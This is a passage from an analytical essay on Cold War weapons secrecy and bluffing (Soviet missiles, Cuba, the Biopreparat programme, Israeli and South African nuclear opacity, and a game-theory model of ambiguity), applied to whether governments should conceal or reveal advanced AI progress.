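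The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in these years, although the logic of preventive war gave it some reason to. In 1957 American bombers still gave it a large advantage, but the Gaither committee, which Eisenhower's government had appointed, warned that by about 1961 a Soviet missile attack might leave the country unable to retaliate in strength. But any American attack risked retaliation, at least against Western Europe, and the United States was rich enough to take the safer course of building its own missiles.

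The United States came closest to considering a first strike after the missile gap had closed. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, an aide on the National Security Council staff, drafted a study of a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces in case the Berlin crisis led to war. The idea was plausible only because the Soviets had so few missiles. No planner could guarantee that the attack would destroy every weapon that could hit an American or European city, and Kennedy never ordered it. Khrushchev's exaggeration had protected him to some extent from such ideas while the Americans believed it. By the time they stopped believing it, they knew that he was weak and roughly where his weapons were.

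Khrushchev's bluff helped to produce a deterrence error, an American build-up that wasn't needed. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that Washington started or accelerated immediately after the Soviet successes of 1957. The Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris were already under way and received more money. To reassure European allies, the United States also stationed 60 Thor missiles in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 Jupiters in Turkey. It's impossible to say how much of this the boasts caused, because Sputnik was a real achievement and the Air Force would have wanted more missiles anyway. But the United States was responding to a Soviet force that did not exist, and its build-up left the Soviet Union further behind. By October 1962, according to Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, the United States could deliver 5,100 nuclear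 weapons on the Soviet Union, which could deliver 300 in return.

Khrushchev won few concessions. His first Berlin ultimatum, which set a six-month deadline for a German peace treaty, lapsed in 1959 when the Western allies refused to give way, although American officials were then at their most worried about Soviet missiles. Britain and France had given up the Sudetenland under similar pressure. One likely reason the allies held firm over Berlin is that the United States already had a nuclear force that could devastate the Soviet Union, regardless of the missile forecasts for 1961.

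### Cuba: hiding instead of boasting

After failing to pass off a small missile force as a large one, Khrushchev tried to enlarge it quickly and in secret. The Soviet Union had hundreds of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, which could reach the United States if placed in Cuba. In May 1962 he decided to send Cuba 24 launchers for one type of missile and 16 for another, along with bombers, air defences and troops. Morgan judges that this would have doubled or tripled the number of Soviet warheads able to reach American targets.

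Historians still disagree about why Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. Morgan thinks his two main motives were to correct the missile imbalance and to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, which was a reasonable fear after Cuban exiles' failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Morgan gives less weight to Khrushchev's need for a success at home and his resentment of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The failed bluff is relevant to several of these motives, but it would be too much to say that it alone caused the deployment.

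Khrushchev planned to announce the missiles in Cuba at the United Nations in November, once it was too late for Kennedy to stop them. Until then, the Soviets concealed the deployment and lied about it. Ships' captains learned their destination only when they opened sealed orders at sea, and TASS described the cargo as farm machinery. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, who did not know about the missiles, passed on Khrushchev's promise that no offensive weapons would go to Cuba.

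After four years of overestimating Soviet strength, American analysts underestimated Moscow's willingness to put missiles in Cuba. In a special estimate of 19 September 1962, they recognised that missiles there would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but judged that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The first missiles had reached the port of Mariel four days earlier.

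Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, later defended its method. He thought that two or three of the more than a thousand reports on Cuba received over six months should have made his staff reconsider, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved other reports from the ground wrong. Lacking direct evidence, his staff looked at Soviet behaviour in earlier crises and concluded that the Soviets were too cautious to take such a risk. The director of the CIA, John McCone, suspected missiles, but on intuition. Kent also wondered whether Soviet leaders had taken the American acceptance of setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos as a sign of weakness. If they had, both governments had misjudged the other's willingness to take risks, which satellite photographs could not show.

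The missed warning lasted longer than it needed to because officials, fearing the consequences of losing a U-2 over Cuba, kept the planes away from the island between 5 September and 14 October. Then a single twelve-minute flight found missile equipment near San Cristobal. The CIA used manuals Penkovsky had photographed to work out when each site would be ready to fire, so Kennedy knew how long he had for diplomacy. He rejected an immediate air strike after hearing that several hundred sorties might destroy only 90% of the missiles, and chose a naval blockade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey.

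Absher believes the United States was within 48 to 72 hours of bombing and invading Cuba. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 40,000 Soviet troops were there, many more than American intelligence had estimated. They also had battlefield nuclear weapons. Morgan writes that Western historians learned of these weapons only at conferences with former Soviet officials that began in the late 1980s.

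## How did the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme for two decades?

The Soviet Union hid most of the largest biological weapons programme in history from the early 1970s until 1992, far longer than the month or so it hid its missiles in Cuba. It did so while belonging to a treaty that banned biological weapons.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, prohibited developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons. A British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but Soviet and American negotiators removed both provisions, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the country's programme at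 the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the expansion mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, feared that his country was falling hopelessly behind in genetic engineering and knew that the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. General Yefim Smirnov ran the old programme, which some of his superiors considered useless, and genetic engineering gave him a way to justify keeping it. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the programme. Several said Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves.

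### A civilian front

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that officially developed medicines and vaccines but actually answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Slides on the 2012 book, held by the University of Maryland (2013), list about 45 Biopreparat facilities, including five main institutes and production plants. Estimates of its staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. The Ministry of Defence also had its own institutes, and the Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of crops and livestock.

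Biopreparat's scientists bred plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, and tried to combine viruses. These engineered strains were not ready until about 1990, and the Soviet Union stockpiled only older types. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan alone could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs and animal feed, so one more organisation buying fermenters attracted little notice. Within Biopreparat, officials used cover stories called legends. The open legend was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15% of its work was civilian. Officials told staff who needed to know more that the institute was developing defences against germ attacks. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, the institute for viruses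 in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

Many others in the programme must have guessed its purpose. Igor Domaradskij, one of Biopreparat's leading scientists, remarked that only someone with his mother's milk still on his lips could have failed to understand. But foreign governments could not use these guesses as evidence, and the secret police, the KGB, had two departments in each institute to control documents and communications. Biopreparat scientists said nobody told them about the treaty banning biological weapons. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but left out the article containing the ban.

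### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machinery ran for several hours, and anthrax spores blew over a ceramics factory and the neighbourhood around it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, and witness accounts of about 105 deaths. Press reports claimed up to a thousand deaths. The true number is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

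Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The lie was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents on the case. In October 1979 the CIA had only émigrés' rumours and thought the evidence insufficient. Analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from that spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. By early 1980 they had concluded that a military accident was the most likely explanation.

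Analysts thought that inhaled anthrax killed within days, but deaths had continued for nearly two months. This was a weak point in their account, and they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He found no sign of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the agency's sources. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk said he had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their version in the United States, and the following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet version.

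Meselson had correctly identified a flaw in the CIA's account, but he was wrong about the cause of the outbreak. Russia let him take a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992, where autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax does to the chest. Researchers had also rediscovered experiments from the 1950s in which the disease took weeks to appear, so inhaled anthrax could also account for the late deaths. By 1993 his team had mapped where the victims had been, and nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. He published the result in 1994.

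The United States had also weakened its own case. In the early 1980s it accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain". Investigators, Meselson among them, eventually found the accusation unsubstantiated. Scientists who had seen the government make one bad claim about Soviet biological weapons had reason to doubt the next, even though it was true.

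### What Western agencies believed

Western governments suspected a programme for years without knowing how large it was. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call American intelligence on the subject "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and a little better in the 1980s. In October 1981 an American intelligence working group saw a "high probability" that the Soviets kept some anthrax for war, but called an active weapons programme at Sverdlovsk only "possible". By 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency said publicly that the Soviet effort was far too big to be peaceful. Wampler and Blanton point out that even Reagan-era accusations understated the effort.

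The programme was easier to hide partly because biological work is dual-use, meaning it can serve peaceful or military ends. A fermenter that grows anthrax for a vaccine can also grow it for a bomb. The treaty allows states to keep germs for protective purposes, and the Soviet Union often did its defensive and offensive work in the same institutes, one of which had developed an anthrax vaccine for humans. Testing a defence may even require building the weapon. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, admitted that Compound 19 had once made copies of American germ bombs and tested them on an island in the Aral Sea, but said this was only to learn how to detect an attack.

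The amount of material is often the best clue to its purpose, but outsiders can seldom measure it. Meselson estimated that the Sverdlovsk leak involved between a few milligrams and a gram of spores, which could have come from defensive research. American weapons experts ridiculed the estimate and thought the leak must have involved pounds. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later supported them, saying the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

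### How the secret came out

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first insider to reveal the programme, after defecting to Britain in 1989. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, puts it in late October, which fits the Kremlin documents he published. They show officials preparing for awkward questions that December and deciding to keep blaming natural causes for Sverdlovsk. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the Foreign Ministry gave way.

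On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a confidential protest. Alibek, who had not yet defected, took a draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had also been sent a misleading memorandum by a senior colleague the day after the protest. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners, so a foreign government could not have relied even on a Soviet leader who wanted to tell the truth.

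British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In November 1986, the Politburo had begun planning to destroy its germ stockpiles and the machines for filling bombs, because a chemical weapons treaty it was negotiating would bring foreign inspectors into the country. But the military obtained repeated extensions, and research on new weapons continued.

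Boris Yeltsin, who became the leader of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct, and he said so publicly that spring. In April he ordered the programme to stop. Alibek defected to the United States that autumn and described it in far more detail. In September Russia had promised Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators delayed by insisting on agreed definitions first and on visits to American military laboratories abroad, and the Russian laboratories stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin replaced Yeltsin at the end of 1999, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

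### Did American disinformation encourage the programme?

Soviet officials justified the programme by saying that the United States had one too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, argued that Washington had helped to create that belief. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how American intelligence used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, and other agents to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work after Nixon had renounced it. Garthoff noted that the Soviet leadership stepped up its own work at about the time it received these reports.

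According to the University of Maryland slides, the operation grew out of an attempt in the 1960s to mislead Moscow about which germs the Americans were working on. It ended in mid-1971, after the FBI mentioned it to arms control officials and one of them alerted the White House. Leitenberg and Zilinskas accept that the operation took place but doubt that it had much influence. They found no reference to it in the available Politburo papers or in any account of the 1971 memorandum in which scientists proposed the new programme, and none of their informants had heard of it.

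This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the relevant Soviet documents are still secret and the informants' clearances were too low for them to see the intelligence that reached the leadership. Garthoff has little direct evidence either. He found an archive index entry for a Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match American chemical and biological weapons, which suggests that Soviet leaders responded to intelligence about them. But the United States did have a biological weapons programme in 1967, so Soviet leaders could have issued the decree without being deceived.

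Ovchinnikov's ambitions and Smirnov's fear of losing his programme would probably have been enough without the false reports. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American capabilities to win money for weapons. The disinformation may have strengthened an existing belief, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" for that reason alone.

The American disinformation also undercut an unusually strong reassurance. The United States had destroyed its stocks in front of journalists and was turning the laboratories over to cancer research. In August 1972 it showed them to a delegation led by the Soviet health minister, who complained that the visit was superficial. Restricted Data's *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012) points out that ending the disinformation could not repair the damage, because Moscow would have had no reason to believe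 an American statement that the earlier reports were fabricated.

### A weapon that could not deter

The Soviet Union flatly denied having biological weapons, whereas an opaque state would have left its rivals guessing. A hidden weapon cannot deter, and Zilinskas writes that Soviet leaders gave up the deterrent value of their biological weapons in return for surprise and the appearance of keeping the treaty. During the same years they exaggerated their chemical weapons, and senior American officials came to believe in a Soviet superiority that did not exist.

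The purpose of the biological weapons is still unclear. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no working missile system for delivering them to the United States. The aircraft assigned to carry the weapons were about 20 medium-range bombers, which suggests targets in Europe or China, and some of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China. Alternatively, the military and its suppliers may have kept the programme growing without any firm plan for using the weapons.

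Because of the concealment, NATO countries would have been badly prepared in a war for engineered diseases they did not know existed. The programme's only known mass casualties were Soviet citizens. Nobody attacked the Soviet sites, before or after Pasechnik defected. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and by 1990 Washington and London wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on arms control and German reunification and did not want to weaken him at home.

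The distrust has outlasted the programme. Russia's three military institutes may no longer do any offensive work, but other governments have little reason to take Russia's word for it. Russian officers have also revived old accusations that the United States uses biological weapons. The Soviet Union made such charges almost continuously from 1949 to 1988, according to CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era*.

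A government could hide military AI work much as Biopreparat hid its weapons, by placing it in an ordinary commercial data centre and telling most of the staff it was something else. But Biopreparat needed only equipment that any large drug maker might buy. Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to pass off as routine.

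## When has refusing to confirm or deny a weapon prevented an attack?

The Soviet Union denied having germ weapons, but Israel has neither confirmed nor denied its nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, leaving its rivals to draw their own conclusions. Much of what outsiders know about the origins of this policy, known as opacity, comes from the historian Avner Cohen and from William Burr of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified government records.

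### From a textile plant to a formula

Israel at first simply hid its nuclear programme. In the late 1950s France agreed to help it build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, that could produce plutonium for bombs. In September 1960 the American ambassador saw the building site from a helicopter and asked what it was. His guide, an Israeli Treasury official, said it was a textile plant. More than fifty years later the official told Cohen and Burr that he had made this up on the spot (*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, 2015).

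In December 1960 American intelligence concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of Israel's Dimona site. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion replied that the reactor was peaceful and would help develop the Negev. Officials in Washington doubted him, but President Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, and they did little more than ask questions and suggest inspections. Cohen and Burr think the secrecy had already given Israel the time it needed. If Washington had found the site a year or two earlier, it might have ended the project by putting pressure on France and on Norway, which supplied heavy water for the reactor.

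President Kennedy wanted American scientists to visit Dimona regularly, and the first team went in May 1961. In July 1963 he warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that the American commitment to Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the site, according to the National Security Archive. Eshkol accepted periodic visits but insisted that the scientists come as guests, not inspectors. In January 1965 they had ten hours at Dimona and could not see inside every building, and their hosts would not discuss uranium that Israel had bought abroad.

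The scientists reported that Dimona had no plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and so could not soon produce a bomb. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) explains that this was wrong. Israel had apparently hidden the plant from every visiting team. The error also affected what Egypt heard, because Washington wanted to use favourable findings to reassure President Gamal Abdel Nasser.

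Meanwhile Israeli leaders had settled on a standard pledge, that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region before another country did. Ben-Gurion used it in conversation in 1962, his deputy defence minister Shimon Peres repeated it to Kennedy in 1963, and Eshkol put it into a memorandum with the United States in March 1965. Cohen writes in *Crossing the Threshold* that the pledge meant at the time that Israel would not test, produce or possess nuclear weapons, although Israel avoided defining "introduce". He believes Israel could have tested a bomb in the second half of 1966. Eshkol refused because a test would have broken the pledge and badly damaged relations with Washington. It might also have provoked Egypt into a war.

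### The strike that Egypt called off

Nasser had threatened since 1960 to wage a preventive war if Israel developed nuclear weapons. Israeli intelligence did not expect him to start a full war over Dimona, but it thought he might bomb the site. Yitzhak Rabin, the head of the Israeli army, feared that other governments would take Egypt's side and forbid Israel to retaliate. In late 1966, before Israel had a nuclear weapon, he gave Dimona's vulnerability as a reason to limit military action against Syria.

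In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, on Israel's border. Israeli accounts usually blame false Soviet reports that Israel was about to attack Syria. Egyptian fighters flew over Dimona on 17 and 26 May, and the Israeli air force could not stop them. According to Cohen's Wilson Center essay *The 1967 Six-Day War*, Egypt planned to bomb Israeli air bases, and probably Dimona, on the morning of 27 May. Nasser apparently cancelled the attack at the last moment, after President Johnson warned him that it would be suicide and the Soviet Union also warned him against it. Cohen relied on Egyptian memoirs and interviews because Egypt's records remain closed.

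Egypt made Dimona a target because it was suspicious of the site. Nasser held back because the United States and the Soviet Union persuaded him to, not because of Israel's opacity.

During the same weeks Israeli scientists assembled two or three improvised nuclear devices. Yitzhak Ya'akov, then a colonel in charge of weapons development, told Cohen in 1999 that he had drawn up a plan to explode one in an empty part of the Sinai if Israel faced destruction. This is one man's memory of events 32 years earlier. Ynet's *Israeli researcher refutes NYT report that Israel had nuclear bomb in '67* reports that Cohen denied that Israel planned such an explosion or had a nuclear capability. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, which describes both the devices and the plan. He may have objected only to press reports that presented a last resort as something Israel intended to do. Egypt did not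 know about the devices, so they cannot have deterred it. Israel attacked Egypt with conventional forces on 5 June and won the war in six days.

### The bargain of 1969

Israel got Washington to accept its policy by leaving the word "introduce" undefined. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, was negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter-bombers to Israel and asked Rabin, by then Israel's ambassador in Washington, what Israel meant by "introducing" nuclear weapons. Rabin thought a country introduced them when it tested one or publicly admitted having one. Warnke thought that having all the parts was enough. In the letters that concluded the sale, each government kept its own interpretation.

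By then Warnke was convinced that Israel was a nuclear power in all but name. Burr and Cohen (2014) describe the argument that followed under President Nixon. Senior Pentagon officials wanted to hold back the Phantoms until Israel gave way. In July 1969 the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, wrote that doing nothing would amount to "a conspiracy with Israel". Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, shared some of these worries but noted in a draft memorandum that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon refused to use the aircraft as leverage.

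On 26 September 1969 Nixon met alone with Golda Meir, the new Israeli prime minister. Historians have found no record of the conversation. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare it or make it visible, and that Nixon agreed to stop pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, one of whom was still trying to schedule the next visit in June.

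Israel gained the most from this bargain. It kept its weapons and received the Phantoms. Its enemies had to allow for an Israeli bomb, but they had no test or announcement to rally other governments against. The secrecy spared Nixon a quarrel with an ally and a public admission that American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Kissinger warned that withholding the aircraft would cause an outcry at home and force the White House to explain why, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. Arab governments may have benefited too, since an undeclared bomb put less pressure on them to build their own. The State Department was still worried about this in 1975, when it declined to tell Congress that Israel had the bomb. It feared that others would treat an American statement as proof, which would cause trouble across the Middle East.

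It is harder to show that opacity kept anyone from attacking. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in October 1973, four years after the bargain. Their armies fought for land that Israel had captured in 1967 and did not try to conquer Israel itself. The two governments may have been wary of the bomb, but with their limited means, a more ambitious attack would probably have failed even if Israel had had no nuclear weapons.

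### South Africa's plan to involve the West

South Africa wanted its bomb to influence Western governments more than its enemies. The white minority government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, but it was isolated because of apartheid and could not count on Western help. Its leaders thought a nuclear weapon might persuade Western governments to help.

According to Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, the country's weapons programme started as a project for peaceful nuclear explosions. It came to light in 1977, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. Under international pressure, the government covered the shafts with concrete and left the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program*. Outsiders had found the site before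 South Africa's enrichment plant delivered its first highly enriched uranium, the explosive material for its bombs, in January 1978.

In 1978 the South African government approved a three-phase strategy. In the first phase, it would neither acknowledge nor deny a nuclear capability. If an enemy threatened the country's territory, it would consider privately telling the United States or other powers about the capability, in the hope that they would step in to prevent a nuclear war. If they did nothing, Barletta writes, the government would consider publicly demonstrating the weapon, perhaps with an underground test.

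South Africa completed six devices, but no surviving record shows that it ever moved to the second phase, and historians know of no invasion that the first phase prevented. The events of 1977 give some idea of how foreign governments might have reacted to a disclosure. When they learned of the test site, Washington offered no protection, and South Africa had to abandon the site. But nobody was threatening South African territory then. The plan was for a crisis in which Washington would have feared that South Africa might use a bomb, and we don't know whether Washington would have intervened.

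F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered an end to the programme. The Cold War was ending, and many in his government no longer saw a need for the weapons. Technicians took apart the six devices and an unfinished seventh in 1990 and 1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk waited until 24 March 1993 to admit that the bombs had existed. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Stumpf said the government had feared that an earlier admission could lead to a confrontation.

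South Africa then had to convince others that no weapons were left, which it had made harder by destroying documents. South African History Online reports that officials destroyed about 12,000 of them, and that this was later explained as a way to keep a future government from rebuilding the bomb. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors came in 1993, and *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) discusses the records of their visits. South Africa could show the inspectors dismantled weapons and let them into its plants, whereas a country that had never had a bomb would have had much less to show.

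### Why an unarmed state might refuse to prove it is unarmed

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small state that may or may not have built advanced weapons and a great power that must decide whether to attack it. Inspectors could determine with certainty whether the weapons exist, but the small state can refuse to admit them.

The great power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist, which would attack an unarmed state but not one it knew to be armed. The small state doesn't know which it faces. Suppose the chances are 30% for a dove, 10% for a hawk and 60% for an opportunist. The risk of attack is then 70% if the state proves that it is unarmed, because hawks and opportunists attack, and 10% if it proves that it is armed, because only hawks do.

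Now suppose the state lets nobody check whether it is armed, and the great power thinks there is an even chance that it is. Whether an opportunist attacks depends on how tempted it is. A weakly tempted one might gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 9 by attacking an armed one. It would lose 4 on average, so it does not attack. A strongly tempted one, which might gain 6 or lose 4, would gain 1 on average and attacks. The table shows the chance of war for two mixtures of opportunists, averaged over armed and unarmed states.

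| Opportunists | Everyone knows who is armed | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% weakly tempted, 10% strongly | 40% | 20% |
| 10% weakly tempted, 50% strongly | 40% | 60% |

Doubt helps an unarmed state in both rows, because it would face a 70% risk of attack if it proved it had no weapons. Doubt hurts an armed state, which would face only a 10% risk if others knew about its weapons. Overall, doubt makes war less likely when most opportunists are only weakly tempted. It makes war more likely when most are strongly tempted, because they take the gamble and some of them attack an armed state.

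Baliga and Sjöström explain why an armed state might stay silent even though it seems to have good reason to let inspectors prove its strength. They assume a small chance that its leader is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but can't tell whether a leader is reckless. If the great power expects normal leaders to keep quiet, it takes an open display as a sign of recklessness and may attack in response.

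Doubt also affects whether the state builds weapons. Visible weapons cut the risk of attack from 70% to 10%, which is a strong reason to build them. Hidden weapons do not change the risk, because the great power has to act on the same guess whether or not the state is armed. They only make an attack less damaging, so a state that can keep others in doubt has less reason to arm. But it cannot stop arming altogether, because if the great power came to think that fewer than one in ten such states were armed, even the weakly tempted opportunists in the example would attack.

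Baliga and Sjöström conclude that forcing a state to accept inspections can push it into building a bomb. In their model, ambiguity is best for every type of great power when weapons are expensive enough that a state often forgoes them if others can't tell whether it is armed, but cheap enough that it would build them if inspections would reveal it was unarmed. If weapons are cheaper, some opportunistic great powers prefer inspections, even though inspections lead to more weapons. The model assumes that inspections are always accurate and that there is only one great power.

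Baliga and Sjöström cite a study according to which Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would encourage an attack. After his capture, he told FBI interviewers in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond when he kept inspectors out. As a prisoner he had reasons to make his decisions look sensible, but this account matches what he had told his colleagues. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a country in Iraq's position, with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to attack if it is growing strong. The doubt meant to deter Iran helped the American government argue for the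 2003 invasion.

### Would opacity protect a country that is still building advanced AI?

Opacity worked best for Israel after 1969, when it already had a bomb, a powerful patron, and enemies who could not easily destroy its weapons.

| Case | Powerful patron | Rival able to strike | Weapon in hand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, May 1967 | Partly: Washington warned Egypt | Yes | Improvised, and unknown to Egypt | Egypt planned a strike and cancelled it |
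| Israel after 1969 | Yes | Much less, after Egypt's defeat | Yes | A limited war in 1973 |
| South Africa, 1980s | No | Doubtful | Yes | No invasion, and no known plan for one |
| Iraq, 2003 | No | Yes | No | Invasion |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and South Africa avoided invasion without a patron, perhaps because nobody was planning one. The cases are still a useful check on the idea that a government could protect an AI project by saying nothing about it.

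The United States and China have no stronger patron that could warn off an attacker, as Johnson did for Israel in 1967, or agree to stop asking questions, as Nixon did. A smaller country that hosted an advanced AI project might have such protection, but a patron can also attract attacks. Iran justified its 2026 attack on Amazon's data centre in Bahrain by citing the support such centres gave the American military.

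Rivals could also strike, since both Washington and Beijing have missiles and skilled hackers. Each side's nuclear arsenal would deter the other, and would do so just as well if both governments were completely open about their AI. A country without nuclear weapons would lack this protection, and its position would be closer to Israel's in May 1967.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A finished weapon protects its owner because it could be used against an attacker at once. In terms of the strike threshold, doubt about whether a state has such a weapon makes the threat seem more likely, but also makes attacking more dangerous. A half-trained AI model cannot be used to retaliate, so doubt about it only makes the threat seem more likely. Baliga and Sjöström similarly suggest that a state which has completed only some steps of a weapons programme may be vulnerable to a preemptive attack.

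AI is less clear-cut than a bomb because a country may have useful systems long before it has the one its rivals fear most. Its models might already be able to break into foreign power grids, and silence about them could make a rival hesitate, much as Israel's silence did. But the rival would not know whether the country was hiding a finished weapon or a project that could still be stopped.

Israel could also keep its promise because the state controlled the project. An American or Chinese government that wanted to say nothing about AI would have to persuade private developers to stop publishing test results and selling access to their models.

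## Should a country that leads in AI reveal its progress or hide it?

Even a government with full control over its developers would have to decide what to let them publish. A model that can shut down foreign power grids deters nobody while it is secret, but a demonstration would prompt rivals to fix the weaknesses in their grids. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this trade-off for secret military capabilities in long peacetime rivalries.

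A tank still works after the enemy has learned about it, but some capabilities may stop working once a rival knows of them, usually because they exploit a weakness that the rival can repair. Green and Long think a state can benefit from revealing such a capability, depending mainly on whether the state could replace it if it were lost and whether the rival is likely to find a counter. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal these capabilities.

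In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write that American leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring told Moscow anyway, and the United States needed years to regain some of its lost tracking ability. In 1983, by contrast, Washington released intercepted radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This was less risky because the Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to change their procedures.

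Secrecy can also weaken the capability it protects. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that forces perform badly with weapons they never practise with. In the 1860s, the French army developed an early machine gun so secretly that the army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the war with Prussia in 1870.

A country that reveals a technology its rivals cannot counter may prompt them to copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion as an objection in a published exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). The risk matters more for AI than for submarine tracking, because a government that announces a new kind of model shows its rivals that such a model can be built, and perhaps which line of research to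 fund, even if it never publishes the method.

### Revealing a weapon to make a rival waste money

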